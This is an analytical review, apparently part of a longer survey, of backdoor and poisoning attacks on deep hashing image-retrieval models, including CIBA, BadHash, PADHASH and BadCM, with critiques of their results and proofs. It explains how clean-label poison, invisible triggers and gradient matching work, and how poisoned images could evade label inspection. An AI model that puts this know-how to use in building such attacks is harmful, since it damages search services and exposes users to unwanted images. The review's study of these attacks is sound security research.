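Reducing the patch's opacity to 60 percent weakened the attack only slightly. At 40 percent, where Gao and colleagues describe the patch as almost imperceptible, the best t-MAP fell to 41.2 percent, and the patch alone accounted for most of that. At 20 percent, the attack hardly worked. A fainter patch also needs a weaker perturbation. With the strongest perturbation and a patch at 40 percent opacity, t-MAP was only 6.6 percent, below the clean model's score.

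The results suggest that CIBA can be either strong or hard to see, with a range in between where it is moderately good at both. But they cover only one target class, and the t-MAP for each opacity is the best of five results, so an attacker who had to choose the perturbation strength in advance might do worse. Gao and colleagues present the experiment as a test of human inspection but do not report showing the images to any viewers, so we don't know how often people would notice a patch at 40 or 60 percent opacity.

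Turner and colleagues found a similar trade-off in classification. When they made their trigger fainter, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough for the class "dog", but 300 were. Using a fully visible trigger at query time raised the success rate to almost 100 percent wherever the faint trigger had achieved more than 20 percent. The owner of a search system may therefore find a conspicuous mark in the queries even if nobody could see it in the training images.

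BadHash makes only faint changes to the images and adds no patch, so a person has much less to notice. Hu and colleagues support this with image-similarity scores and sample pictures. They do not report having people or programs inspect the labels.

### What a program may notice

A perturbation too faint for people to notice can move an image a long way in a network's feature space, and the network may then no longer recognise the yurt in it. The argument above would then fail, because the image would still fit its label for a person but not for the program. Whether this happens depends on how the owner trained the network.

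If the network trained on the poisoned data, the program may miss the poison because the network has learned the backdoor. Confident learning does not prevent this, because the network that scores an image has still trained on other images with the same trigger. If the data is split into four parts and contains 60 poisoned images, each network trains on about 45 of them. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with "yurt", more than 40 poisoned images were enough for a t-MAP above 60 percent. A classifier trained for confident learning might also learn to associate the trigger with "yurt" and confidently give that label to the remaining 15 or so images.

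Dirty-label poison could escape in the same way. If a training set contains 100 birds with a trigger and the label "yurt", each of the four networks trains on about 75 of them. Turner and colleagues found that roughly 75 such images were enough to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier. The network could then predict "yurt" for the other 25 birds, matching their false labels, though a person would still see the mistake at once. This is an inference from the two attacks, and neither group tested confident learning.

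Turner and colleagues recorded losses during training and found that their clean-label poisoned images had losses similar to those of untouched images, and often much lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the losses stayed high throughout training. A program that flags high-loss images as possibly mislabelled would therefore miss the poisoned images, or even rate them as unusually reliable.

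A network trained only on trusted images should be more useful because it has not learned the backdoor. CIBA calculates its perturbation to push target images away from their class in the code space of a clean hashing model. An owner with a similar clean model could compare each image's code with those of other images with the same label. If most yurt images had codes within 6 bits of one another and a few dozen were 20 bits away, those few dozen would stand out. Nearest-neighbour filters use a related idea. The test could also detect BadHash's poisoned images, since Hu and colleagues train its image generator to bring each one's code close to that of another class. Neither group reports this test, so how well it would work can only be inferred.

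Detection would probably be only a partial success. CIBA's patch works partly on clean models too, so it may cancel some of the perturbation's effect. The owner's clean model could also differ from the attacker's surrogate model and react less strongly to the perturbation. If the owner has only about a thousand trusted images, the model may be too inaccurate to separate poisoned yurts from unusual ones. Images scattered in many directions may not clearly resemble any other class, and confident learning's default rule would then ignore them. Ranking images by the probability of their own label would be more likely to catch them.

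Whether the poison is removed may depend on what the owner does with the flagged images. Suppose the program flags 300 of 10,000 images, including all 60 poisoned ones. A person checking whether the 300 labels are right will find 60 yurts labelled "yurt" and put them back, unless they notice the patch. In Turner and colleagues' test with dirty-label poison, human review confirmed that the flagged images were suspicious, but here it would clear the poisoned ones. Deleting all 300 images without review would get rid of the poison, but also 240 good images, or 2.4 percent of the training set.

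## Perturbations that scatter the target class: the CIBA attack

When a photograph is correctly labelled, a network can learn from its content, so training does little to make the network respond to a patch in the corner. Turner and colleagues overcame this problem in image classifiers by perturbing the photographs before adding the patch.

Gao and colleagues argue that the same remedy works less well on hashing models, and they designed CIBA, the "confusing perturbations-induced backdoor attack", to improve on it. They first described the attack in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2021) and presented the final version of the paper at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2023.

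### Why an adversarial perturbation leaves the class compact

A classifier compares each training image with a label, so a truck perturbed to look like a bird to the network gets a high loss whatever happens to the other trucks. Pairwise training of a hashing model compares images only with one another. If a perturbation moves every truck's code in the same way, the codes stay similar, and pairs of perturbed trucks still fit their labels.

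The table shows this for three images of one class, with 6-bit codes. An adversarial perturbation is meant to move each code as far as possible from its original value, at most flipping every bit. The last column shows codes deliberately spread out instead.

| | Original code | Every bit flipped | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | + + − + + − | − − + − − + | + + + − − + |
| Image B | + + − + + + | − − + − − − | − − − + − + |
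| Image C | + − − + + − | − + + − − + | − − + − + − |
| Distance A to B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Distance A to C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Distance B to C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average distance from the original code | 0 | 6 | 3.3 |

Flipping every bit moves each image's code by the full 6 bits but leaves all three distances between images unchanged, so the class stays as compact as before. Any two codes still agree in the same positions after the flip, so their inner product is the same: (−h)·(−h′) = h·h′.

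Under the HashNet loss, training pulls the codes of a similar pair together with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + exp(α h·h′)). The next table uses this formula to show the effect on training for 48-bit codes with α = 0.1. In this example, the target class has 100 images, 60 of them poisoned, and all 100 codes were identical before the perturbation.

| Perturbation | Pull between two poisoned images (1,770 pairs) | Pull between a poisoned and an untouched image (2,400 pairs) |
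|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Every bit flipped | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| Scattered at random | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Without a perturbation, almost none of these pairs produce a significant training gradient, so learning the patch would barely reduce the loss. A perturbation that flips every bit of the poisoned images' hash codes doesn't change the loss for pairs of poisoned images, but it creates a strong gradient pulling poisoned and untouched images together. An adversarial perturbation should therefore help the attacker, even on a hashing model.

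The total pull over all pairs is about 2,100 for scattered codes and 2,400 for flipped ones, so the advantage of scattering must come from what the poisoned images have in common. If a perturbation shifts all their codes in the same direction, the network can learn to recognise that shared change and use it to bring the images back to their class, but if the codes shift in many different directions, the patch is the most obvious thing the images still share. This is a plausible explanation of CIBA's advantage, but the calculation cannot prove it. The victim also starts from a network the attacker has not seen, so the codes the attacker calculates in advance are only a guide to what happens in training.

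The argument is weaker for CSQ and DPN because these methods compare each image with a preset code for its class. If a perturbation moved the whole class away from its preset code, every image would have a high loss, much as in classification.

### The objective

CIBA looks for a small perturbation ηᵢ for each of the M images that the attacker poisons. Gao and colleagues call these "confusing perturbations" and calculate them on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's. If F(x) is the surrogate's code for image x, the objective is to

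maximise λD + (1 − λ)S, with no pixel changed by more than ε.

D is the dispersion within the class, the average of d(F(xᵢ + ηᵢ), F(xⱼ + ηⱼ)) over all pairs of poisoned images. S is the shift away from the class, the average of d(F(xᵢ + ηᵢ), F(xᵢ)) over the poisoned images. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only the shift counts and the objective is the ordinary adversarial one, to 1, where only the dispersion counts.

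For the three images above, flipping every bit gives D = 1.3 and S = 6, while scattering the codes gives D = 4 and S = 3.3. With λ = 0.8, the objective is 2.3 for the flipped codes and 3.9 for the scattered codes, so it favours scattering.

The two goals partly conflict, and a simplified case shows how λ settles the conflict. Suppose that all the images start with the same code, that the class is large, and that the perturbation can flip any bit of any image. If a share p of the images flips in each position, then S = pK and D is close to 2p(1 − p)K. The best share is

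p = 1/2 + (1 − λ)/(4λ), or 1 if this formula gives more than 1.

For 48-bit codes, the results are as follows.

| λ | Average shift from the original code | Average distance between images |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 48 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 36 bits | 18 bits |
| 0.8 | 27 bits | 23.6 bits |
| 1 | 24 bits | 24 bits |

In this idealised case, a low weight on dispersion has no effect, because the best solution is still to flip every bit. The solution barely changes between λ = 0.8 and λ = 1. A completely scattered class has also moved away from its old position by half its bits, so dispersion also causes considerable shift.

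When Gao and colleagues varied λ, dispersion alone (λ = 1) gave the highest t-MAP on two of their three datasets, and λ = 0.8 was best on the third. The shift term therefore seems to add little once the weight on dispersion is high. The 2021 abstract describes the perturbation only as dispersing the target images, while the 2023 abstract mentions both terms.

### What the patch contributes

The confusing perturbation appears only in the training images. The trigger is a separate patch, which the attacker puts on the poisoned images and later on the queries. CIBA also optimises this patch on the surrogate model, by minimising the average distance between the codes of patched images and a code that represents the target class.

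The perturbation moves a poisoned image's code away from those of other trucks, while the patch moves it towards them. During training, the network has to bring the code back to the truck cluster. Learning to respond more strongly to the patch is an easy way to reduce the loss, because the patch already moves the code in that direction. A plain square would not do this at the start of training.

The results for "yurt" suggest that the patch matters about as much as the perturbation. With correct labels, CIBA's optimised patch had a t-MAP about 32 points higher than BadNets' fixed patch, and adding the best perturbation raised it by another 33.

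### Theorem 1 and an error in its bound

Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for dispersion. They first claim that an adversarial perturbation at its maximum flips every bit of the images' codes, which leaves the average distance between the codes unchanged. Theorem 1 then sets an upper bound on what dispersion can achieve. The first term of that bound corresponds to the largest possible average distance between M codes of K bits.

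This maximum is easy to work out. Take one bit position, and suppose that a of the M codes have +1 there and the other M − a have −1. The number of pairs that differ in this position is a(M − a), which is largest when the codes split evenly and is then M²/4. Over K positions, the distances between all pairs add up to at most KM²/4. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the average distance is at most

(KM²/4) ÷ (M(M − 1)/2) = KM/(2(M − 1)).

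The term in the theorem, KM/(4(M − 1)), is half as large. The smallest possible example shows that it cannot be right. Two one-bit codes, + and −, have an average distance of 1. For M = 2 and K = 1, the formula above gives 1, but the theorem's term gives 1/2.

The cause is apparently a mismatch in counting. The proof uses M²/4 as the maximum number of differing pairs in each position, which counts each pair once. It then seems to divide by M(M − 1), which counts each pair twice, as (i, j) and (j, i). *Block Erasure Channel and Block z-Channel with Bounded Decoders and Finite Blocklength* (2026), a paper on error-correcting codes, counts differing pairs in both orders. For binary codes, its formula gives a maximum of M²/2 in each position, twice the figure in the proof of Theorem 1.

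The error is large at realistic sizes. For 60 poisoned images and 48-bit codes, the theorem's term is 12.2 bits, while the correct maximum is 24.4. Random codes differ in 24 positions on average, so even they would exceed the printed limit.

The argument for dispersion does not depend on the missing factor of two, because flipping every bit preserves all the distances and the corrected limit leaves even more room to scatter the class than the printed one. But the theorem only limits how far apart the codes could be. It does not prove that a perturbation too faint to notice can push them that far, or that a network trained on scattered images will learn the trigger.

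The comparison with an adversarial perturbation is also less clear in practice, because such a perturbation rarely flips every bit. Suppose the codes start out identical and each of the 48 bits flips with 90 percent probability, independently in each image. The codes of two images will then differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 48 ≈ 8.6 positions on average. An imperfect adversarial perturbation therefore scatters the class somewhat by accident, so CIBA's lead over it should be smaller than the idealised argument suggests.

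### What each part adds in the experiments

In the main experiments, the victim models use VGG-11, an 11-layer image-recognition network. Gao and colleagues poison 60 training images at a time and test five target classes on each of the ImageNet, Places365 and MS-COCO datasets. To separate the effects of the attack's parts, they compare CIBA with versions that use the same patch but a different perturbation, or none. The table gives the results on ImageNet with 48-bit codes. The last two columns are calculated from the t-MAP scores.

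| Training images | t-MAP | Gain over clean model | Change from patch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison (clean model) | 19.2% | | |
| Patch only | 54.8% | 35.6 | |
| Patch and random noise | 48.9% | 29.7 | −5.9 |
| Patch and adversarial perturbation | 68.8% | 49.6 | +14.0 |
| Patch and confusing perturbation (CIBA) | 74.7% | 55.5 | +19.9 |

The MAP for ordinary queries stayed almost the same in every case.

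The patch alone accounts for almost two thirds of CIBA's gain over the clean model. Random noise made the attack slightly weaker, so the perturbation has to disturb the features that the network uses, not just change the pixels. The adversarial perturbation does this and adds 14.0 points, compared with 19.9 for the confusing perturbation. The 5.9-point difference comes from scattering the class.

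The attack's central idea brings a modest improvement, a lead of 5.9 points on five target classes. This is consistent with the argument that adversarial perturbation works less well on hashing models, but it also shows that the older method still works fairly well. Because results differ greatly between target classes, the lead is not strong evidence that CIBA would do better on most others.

An average can also hide how much a perturbation helps. With "tennis ball" as the target, the patch alone scored so high that a perturbation could have added at most 11.4 points. The perturbation probably matters most for target classes where the patch alone fails.

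The attack can also work with fewer poisoned images. The 2021 version reports a t-MAP of 63 percent on ImageNet with 48-bit codes and only 40 poisoned images, though these make up 40 percent of the target class's training images.

t-MAP shows that the attack got stronger, but not why. To test their explanation, Gao and colleagues also measured how much attention the trained models paid to the trigger, and they take the results as evidence that the confusing perturbation makes a model learn more about it. They present this comparison as a chart and do not discuss any figures. The measurement bears directly on the mechanism, which makes it a useful addition to t-MAP. However, a model can respond strongly to a patch without placing the image among the right neighbours, so attention alone would not show that the backdoor works.

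### When the attacker does not know the victim model

Gao and colleagues also test CIBA with surrogates that differ from the victim in hashing method, code length or architecture. They conclude that CIBA is effective across a range of settings, but the three tests are not equally demanding.

Code length is probably the easiest difference for an attacker to overcome. The hash layer is only the last layer of the network, so 32-bit and 64-bit models built on VGG-11 compute their codes from much the same features. A perturbation that disturbs those features should scatter the codes in both models, even though the individual bits don't correspond between them.

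Attacking an unknown hashing method is somewhat harder, because the loss function affects how tightly each class clusters and so how far the perturbation has to move an image. HashNet and DCH both train on similar and dissimilar pairs, so the reasoning behind dispersion applies to both. Transferring the attack from a pairwise method to CSQ would be a stricter test, because CSQ also assigns each class a target hash code.

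A different architecture changes the features, which makes it the most realistic test of an outsider's chances. Gao and colleagues ran this test in two ways. In the first, the attacker prepares the poison on a single surrogate whose architecture differs from the victim's. In the second, the attacker uses an ensemble of several surrogates to find perturbations that work on all of them. Only the first shows what happens when the victim's architecture is unknown, because the ensemble includes that architecture.

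In both versions, the attacker also poisons 90 percent of the target class on ImageNet. An attacker who can alter that much of a class without knowing which network the owner uses is rather unusual. The tests therefore don't measure how well CIBA would work for an outsider who controls only a small part of the class.

### Results from another group

Zhou and colleagues later ran CIBA on Pascal VOC, a dataset of about 11,000 photographs with 20 object categories, to compare it with their own attack. They included CSQ and networks other than VGG-11 in their experiments, as well as SIG, an older clean-label attack for classifiers that alters only images of the target class. The table gives the results for 64-bit codes in percent and CIBA's lead in percentage points.

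| Hashing method and network | SIG, t-MAP | CIBA, t-MAP | CIBA's lead | Clean model, MAP | CIBA, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashNet, VGG19 | 60.4 | 86.3 | 25.9 | 72.0 | 66.1 |
| HashNet, AlexNet | 46.0 | 79.6 | 33.6 | 59.7 | 56.9 |
| CSQ, VGG19 | 72.5 | 79.8 | 7.3 | 60.9 | 56.1 |
| CSQ, AlexNet | 54.3 | 68.2 | 13.9 | 52.1 | 50.4 |

The table leaves out a third network, ResNet50. Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same MAP and t-MAP for CIBA on ResNet50 with HashNet as with CSQ, which may be a copying mistake.

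CIBA was stronger than SIG in all four cases, but its lead was much larger against HashNet than against CSQ, because SIG did better against CSQ than against HashNet while CIBA did worse. This pattern would be expected if an attack designed for classifiers suffers mainly under pairwise training, which uses only the relations between images. But SIG and CIBA also have different triggers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scattering the class. Testing adversarial and confusing perturbations with the same patch, on both HashNet and CSQ, would show that effect much more clearly.

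CIBA lowered the MAP for ordinary queries by about 2 to 6 points, a larger drop than Gao and colleagues found on ImageNet. An owner who knew what score to expect might notice a 6-point drop.

The amount of poison may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues use a poison rate of 10 percent for their own attack and say they kept the other attacks' set-up consistent with it. If that includes CIBA's poison rate, they poisoned a far larger share of the training set than the 0.6 percent in the main ImageNet experiments. They also report no t-MAP for a clean model in their comparison, so CIBA's scores of 68 to 86 percent probably overstate what the poisoning itself achieved.

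## Generated images with invisible triggers: the BadHash attack

CIBA's perturbation is hard to see, but the attack still needs a visible patch, at least in the queries. Hu and colleagues designed BadHash in 2022 to work without one. Its generator, a neural network, redraws each chosen training photograph so that it looks unchanged to a person but carries faint features of a different class, called the confusing class.

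Suppose the target class is "truck" and the confusing class is "bird". The attacker passes some photographs of trucks through the generator and puts the results in the training set, still labelled "truck". The hashing model detects birdlike features in these images but is trained to give them codes like those of other trucks. It can do this by learning to treat the generator's faint bird features as a sign of a truck. Later, the attacker passes a photograph of a cat through the generator and submits the result as a query, and the search returns images of trucks.

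The training set may also contain images of real birds labelled "bird", so the model has to separate the generator's faint birds from real ones. If it did this badly, ordinary searches for birds would return trucks. Hu and colleagues report MAP only as an average over all classes, which could hide such damage.

### The three networks

The first network, LabCLN (label-based contrastive learning network), processes only labels. It uses the label of the confusing class to produce a set of features that steers the generator, along with a "centroid code", a hash code meant to represent the middle of that class.

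LabCLN is trained with three loss terms. The contrastive loss uses two versions of each label, at least one of which is softened by shifting a little weight from the named class to the others. It pulls the features of the two versions together and pushes the features of different labels apart. The "quality" loss is the distance between the network's real-valued outputs and their signs, and minimizing it limits the information lost when the features become a binary code. The classification loss compares the original label with the label the network predicts from its features, so that the features still identify the class.

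None of these terms, as printed, involves a hashing model. The centroid code for "bird" therefore need not resemble the codes that a trained hashing model gives to photographs of birds, and it may be little more than an arbitrary code reserved for that class.

The second network is the generator, G. It takes a photograph x and the features r of the confusing class and produces an altered photograph x′ = G(x, r). Its training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

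- the Hamming distance loss, d(F(x′), h), where F is a surrogate hashing model and h is the centroid code, which makes the added features strong enough to move the image's code;
- the reconstruction loss, which adds up the pixel differences between x′ and x and a score called LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look to people, and so keeps the change faint;
- the backdoor loss, which depends on the third network and makes the altered image look natural while strengthening its confusing features.

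The third network, the discriminator, has one output for each class and one more for "generated". The table shows the target outputs for an example with three classes and a photograph of a truck.

| Image and network in training | Truck | Bird | Cat | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original truck, discriminator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered truck, discriminator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered truck, generator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

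In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the generator and the discriminator have entirely opposing objectives. Here their objectives conflict only in the last column, where the discriminator learns to detect altered images and the generator learns to evade detection. Both are trained towards a high output for "bird". Because the discriminator also trains on real photographs with their own labels, the "bird" term probably does more than the centroid code to add features of actual birds to the altered truck image.

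The Hamming distance loss moves every poisoned image towards the same code. This shared shift would be a weakness in CIBA, because the model could learn it instead of the patch. BadHash has no patch, and the shift itself is the trigger. That could also explain why the attack would work even if the centroid code had little to do with real birds. The generator's changes only need to have something in common that the model can learn.

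### A new trigger for every image

BadHash calculates a separate change for each photograph instead of repeating one patch as CIBA does. An inspector looking through the class "truck" therefore sees no repeated mark and cannot use one poisoned image as a template for finding the others.

Hu and colleagues magnified the differences between original and poisoned images to make them visible, multiplying them by 3 for every attack in their comparison and by 50 in an extra set of pictures for BadHash. This requires the original photographs. An owner who had kept the originals, or only their checksums, could detect any alteration, however faint. That would not help with new images that an attacker had altered before uploading them.

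The changes are fainter on ImageNet than on MS-COCO. Hu and colleagues' scores correspond to a typical change of about 1.9 brightness levels per pixel on ImageNet and 5.6 on MS-COCO.

Dropping the patch also makes the attack less convenient, because every BadHash query has to go through the generator first, whereas anyone can paste CIBA's patch onto a photograph.

### Results on ImageNet and MS-COCO

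The main experiments cover 90 combinations of dataset, network, hashing method and code length. The target classes are shoes, roosters, lizards, dogs and hedgehogs on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and "humanity", computers and cars on MS-COCO. The poison rate is below 1 percent. Hu and colleagues prepare the poison on a surrogate from the victim's network family but trained with the other hashing method, so they use HashNet surrogates to attack CSQ models and CSQ surrogates to attack HashNet models. They also take the queries from outside the victim's dataset, so for a model trained on ImageNet, they add the trigger to photographs from MS-COCO.

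In Hu and colleagues' ImageNet tests against CSQ with 64-bit codes, BadHash reached a t-MAP of 0.912, compared with 0.613 for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack at the same poison rate. ISSBA, a 2020 attack that hides a separate trigger in each image but gives the images false labels, reached 0.852 at a poison rate of 5 percent. BadHash therefore did better than ISSBA with less than a fifth of the poison rate and, by Hu and colleagues' account, without false labels. Its lead over ISSBA was larger on MS-COCO, where BadHash scored 0.771 and ISSBA scored 0.486.

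Hu and colleagues report no t-MAP for a clean model given the same queries. This omission probably matters less for BadHash on ImageNet than for CIBA, whose patch moves images towards the target class even without poisoning. BadHash's generator moves them towards the confusing class instead, so a clean model should return few images of the target class.

It matters more on MS-COCO, where a clean model can already score high for target labels that include people. The table shows t-MAP on MS-COCO with 64-bit codes.

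| Victim network | Target class | Against CSQ | Against HashNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | humanity | 0.569 | 0.846 |
| ResNet34 | computers | 0.237 | 0.760 |
| ResNet101 | cars | 0.592 | 0.805 |
| VGG13 | humanity | 0.795 | 0.946 |
| VGG16 | computers | 0.578 | 0.695 |
| VGG19 | cars | 0.636 | 0.830 |

The ResNet34 model with "computers" as its target largely resisted the attack under CSQ, with a t-MAP of 0.22 to 0.24 at all three code lengths. The ResNet101 model with "cars" scored 0.975 at 32 bits but only 0.592 at 64. Each network in a family has a different target class, so it is unclear whether the network or the class caused a weak score.

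The printed averages for MS-COCO against CSQ also do not match the individual results. At 64 bits, Hu and colleagues print 0.554, but the six scores above average 0.568. The gap is wider at 32 bits, where they print 0.544 and the scores average 0.635. The attack was therefore somewhat stronger than the printed averages suggest, though still uneven.

Hu and colleagues conclude that poisoning causes no significant decline in ordinary MAP. They give clean-model figures only for ResNet50 and VGG11 on ImageNet, which allows 12 direct comparisons. The largest drop is 0.008, so the claim holds for those cases. They give no clean-model figures for MS-COCO. In the comparison of attacks on ImageNet, the BadHash model had the lowest ordinary MAP, 0.846, while the other three models scored 0.875 to 0.885.

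Zhou and colleagues retested BadHash in 2025 on Pascal VOC with 64-bit codes. Three of them had also worked on BadHash, so the test was not independent. The t-MAP ranged from 70 to 88 percent. On VGG19 and AlexNet, BadHash was less than 2 points ahead of CIBA, which suggests that the invisible trigger does not weaken the attack.

Two of the 2022 findings did not carry over. BadHash worked 6 to 10 points better against HashNet than against CSQ on all three networks, the opposite of the ImageNet result. With HashNet, it also lowered ordinary MAP by 10 points on VGG19 and 8 on AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues may have used much more poison, as they did in their tests of CIBA, and that could explain the drop in MAP.

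The 2022 experiments include no tests against defences.

### When the network family is unknown

In the main experiments, the attacker correctly guesses the victim's network family. Hu and colleagues also test each surrogate against victims from several families. The table gives t-MAP at 64 bits for victims built on ResNet34, VGG13 and DenseNet121, in that order. The second column gives each surrogate's ordinary MAP on ImageNet, because the results that overlap with the main experiments mostly match those for that dataset.

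| Surrogate | Surrogate's own MAP | Against CSQ victims | Against HashNet victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, HashNet | 0.657 | 0.901, 0.807, 0.900 | 0.691, 0.541, 0.548 |
| VGG11, HashNet | 0.759 | 0.947, 0.955, 0.965 | 0.871, 0.898, 0.982 |
| VGG11, CSQ | 0.815 | 0.982, 0.984, 0.973 | 0.960, 0.976, 0.660 |
| ResNet50, CSQ | 0.875 | 0.969, 0.936, 0.972 | 0.924, 0.846, 0.930 |

Using a surrogate from the same architecture family as the victim gave the attacker little advantage. Poison from the VGG11 surrogates worked better on ResNet34 than poison from ResNet50 did, whichever hashing methods the surrogate and victim used. The surrogate's accuracy seems to matter more, since the least accurate of the four produced the weakest poison against all six victims. However, the most accurate surrogate did not produce the strongest poison, and four surrogates are too few to establish a rule.

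In the transfer experiment, poison from the HashNet version of ResNet50 scored 0.901 against a CSQ model on ResNet34. In the main experiments, the same surrogate, victim network, hashing method and code length gave 0.616, with "roosters" as the target. Hu and colleagues do not name the target class in the transfer experiment, so a different class may explain the gap.

### Whether BadHash keeps its labels

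Hu and colleagues describe BadHash as a clean-label attack, but Li and colleagues say it has to change the labels of its poisoned images.

The confusion probably comes from the description of the experiments, where Hu and colleagues write that they add poisoned samples "into the training data with the target label". Read alone, this could mean that they relabelled images from other classes. But just before it, they say that they chose images from five ImageNet classes and three MS-COCO classes as the "poisoned class", and they list the same number of target labels for each dataset. If the poisoned classes are the target classes, an altered picture of a shoe keeps its original label, "shoes", which is also the target label.

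Hu and colleagues also say that they move poisoned images close to the centroid code to push them into the target cluster, as if the code belonged to the target class. This is harder to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the code comes from the confusing label and serves to obscure what the image originally showed. Obscuring the image this way would make no sense if the confusing class and the target class were the same, because making a truck look more like a truck would not push the model to learn a trigger.

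The text therefore supports the clean-label reading much better than Li and colleagues' reading, although its wording is careless. Li and colleagues state their reading without arguing for it. Zhou and colleagues also describe BadHash as leaving the labels unchanged, but this adds little independent support because the papers share authors.

The disagreement affects Li and colleagues' comparison of the two attacks. For their version of BadHash, they chose images at random from the whole training set, limited the change at each pixel, and gave every chosen image the target label. On their 100-class ImageNet set, with 0.05 percent of the images poisoned, this version had a success rate of 1.1 percent against CSQ and 20.2 percent against DPN, compared with 78.2 and 82.6 percent for PADHASH.

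These figures do not measure the attack that Hu and colleagues defined. The false labels may well have helped BadHash, and the clean-label version might have done even worse with so few images. But a generator meant to disguise one class may work poorly when applied to pictures from every class. Li and colleagues did not run the clean-label version, so the size of PADHASH's advantage over it is unknown.

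BadHash's success rate also rises steeply with the poison rate. In the same experiment, it reached 82.6 percent against CSQ and 95.2 percent against DPN at a poison rate of 0.5 percent. On MS-COCO, raising the poison rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent increased the success rate against CSQ from 2 to 86 percent. With correct labels, a poison rate of 0.5 percent on the paper's ImageNet set would take up half of the target class.

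The two attacks also differ in scope, since BadHash is meant to work on any photograph that has gone through the generator, while PADHASH affects only photographs chosen before training. The comparison suggests that PADHASH needs fewer poisoned images for its narrower purpose, but it is not evidence that BadHash fails a label check, because Li and colleagues introduced the false labels themselves.

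### Which attack came first

Gao and colleagues posted the first version of CIBA in September 2021, about ten months before the BadHash preprint appeared in July 2022. Hu and colleagues still call BadHash "the very first work" on backdoor attacks against hashing-based image retrieval, and Zhou and colleagues repeated the claim in 2025. The claim is wrong by preprint date, although BadHash reached a conference in 2022, a year before CIBA.

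In another version of the abstract, Hu and colleagues claim more narrowly that BadHash is the first "generative-based" attack of this kind. CIBA is consistent with that claim because it optimises its perturbations directly and uses a patch.

### Later attacks with invisible triggers

Two attacks from 2024 extend invisible triggers to retrieval across images and text. Cross-modal hashing gives pictures and captions codes in the same space, so either can be used to retrieve the other. *Invisible Black-Box Backdoor Attack against Deep Cross-Modal Hashing Retrieval*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (April 2024), gives every poisoned sample its own hidden trigger, as BadHash does. Its trigger generator also learns from the other half of the pair, for example from the caption when the attacker alters the picture. The attack uses a substitute hashing model in place of the unknown victim model, and a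 "confusing perturbation" directs the victim model's attention to the trigger, much as in CIBA. The paper presents the attack as the first on cross-modal hashing and reports better results than earlier methods, but its abstract does not describe the attack as clean-label.

In *BadCM*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) confine their changes to the parts of a picture that matter most to its caption. They cover one object at a time and measure how far the match between picture and caption falls, then hide the trigger in the most important regions, using up to 30 percent of the image. On MS-COCO, this gave almost the same t-MAP as altering the whole picture, 71.6 against 71.7 percent, with a smaller change to the image. Most of the models they attack do not use hashing. Against DCMH, which does, the attack had a t-MAP of 71.4 percent with a VGG-16 network and 65.1 percent with ResNet50, close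 to the results for BadNets' visible patch.

BadCM is a dirty-label attack with a poison rate of 5 percent. When Zhang and colleagues poison a picture of giraffes with "car" as the target, they also change its label to "car". Inspecting the labels could catch this however well the trigger is hidden, and a program could also detect the mismatch by comparing the new label with the unchanged caption.

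## Poisoning without a trigger: the PADHASH attack

BadHash hides its trigger well, but the attacker still has to pass every query through a generator. PADHASH, which Li and colleagues described in March 2025, does not modify the query, so inspecting queries will not reveal the attack. Before the owner trains the model, the attacker picks an ordinary photograph, such as one of a cat, and poisons the training set so that a search with that photograph returns trucks. The poisoned images show trucks and are labeled correctly.

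Li and colleagues suggest two ways to use the attack. The attacker could spread the chosen photograph on social media so that people who search with it receive violent or explicit images. Or the attacker could pose as an ordinary user, submit the photograph and publicise the results to damage the search service's reputation. The second seems more practical because it doesn't depend on strangers searching with one particular picture.

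Li and colleagues call PADHASH the first data poisoning attack on deep hashing. CIBA and BadHash also poison training data, so the claim can hold only for attacks that work without a trigger.

### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

*Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes targeted poisoning, which controls a model's behaviour on test images fixed in advance, from backdoors, which respond to a special pattern such as a patch. By that definition, PADHASH is targeted poisoning. Li and colleagues call the chosen photograph a "clean trigger image", but it contains no pattern that an attacker could copy onto another photograph to get the same result.

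*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes targeted poisoning as effectively a backdoor that only one image can trigger. The attacker has to choose that image before training but never alters it, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose the query image later but has to alter it.

### How gradient matching works

At each step, the training program calculates the gradient g of the loss and changes the network's weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is a small step size.

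The simplest way to make the cat photograph retrieve trucks would be to add it to the training set with the label "truck". Training would reduce the photograph's high initial loss by moving its code towards those of trucks. But someone inspecting the labels could notice the false one.

Training changes the weights only through gradients, so a different image with the same gradient would have the same effect. Let G_v be the gradient that the chosen cat photograph would produce with the false label, and G_p the average gradient of n altered truck images with their correct label. If the two are equal, the n truck images together change the weights exactly as n mislabelled copies of the cat photograph would.

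The match doesn't have to be perfect. After a small step along G_p, the photograph's loss under the false label changes by about

−η G_v·G_p.

The loss therefore falls whenever the inner product is positive, which means that the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. Geiping and colleagues' attack, also called Witches' Brew, targets image classifiers. It alters the training images, within a limit on the change to each pixel, to minimise

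1 − cos(G_v, G_p), where cos(G_v, G_p) = G_v·G_p / (|G_v| |G_p|).

This is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The attacker can only calculate these gradients on a surrogate model with fixed weights, but the victim's weights change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues prove that the false-label loss falls if the gradient of the whole training set stays aligned with G_v and the steps are small enough. (The ratio of the gradients' lengths is inverted in their proposition but correct in the proof.) The proof assumes that the alignment lasts, so they tested this assumption experimentally. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training with poisoned data but turned negative with clean data.

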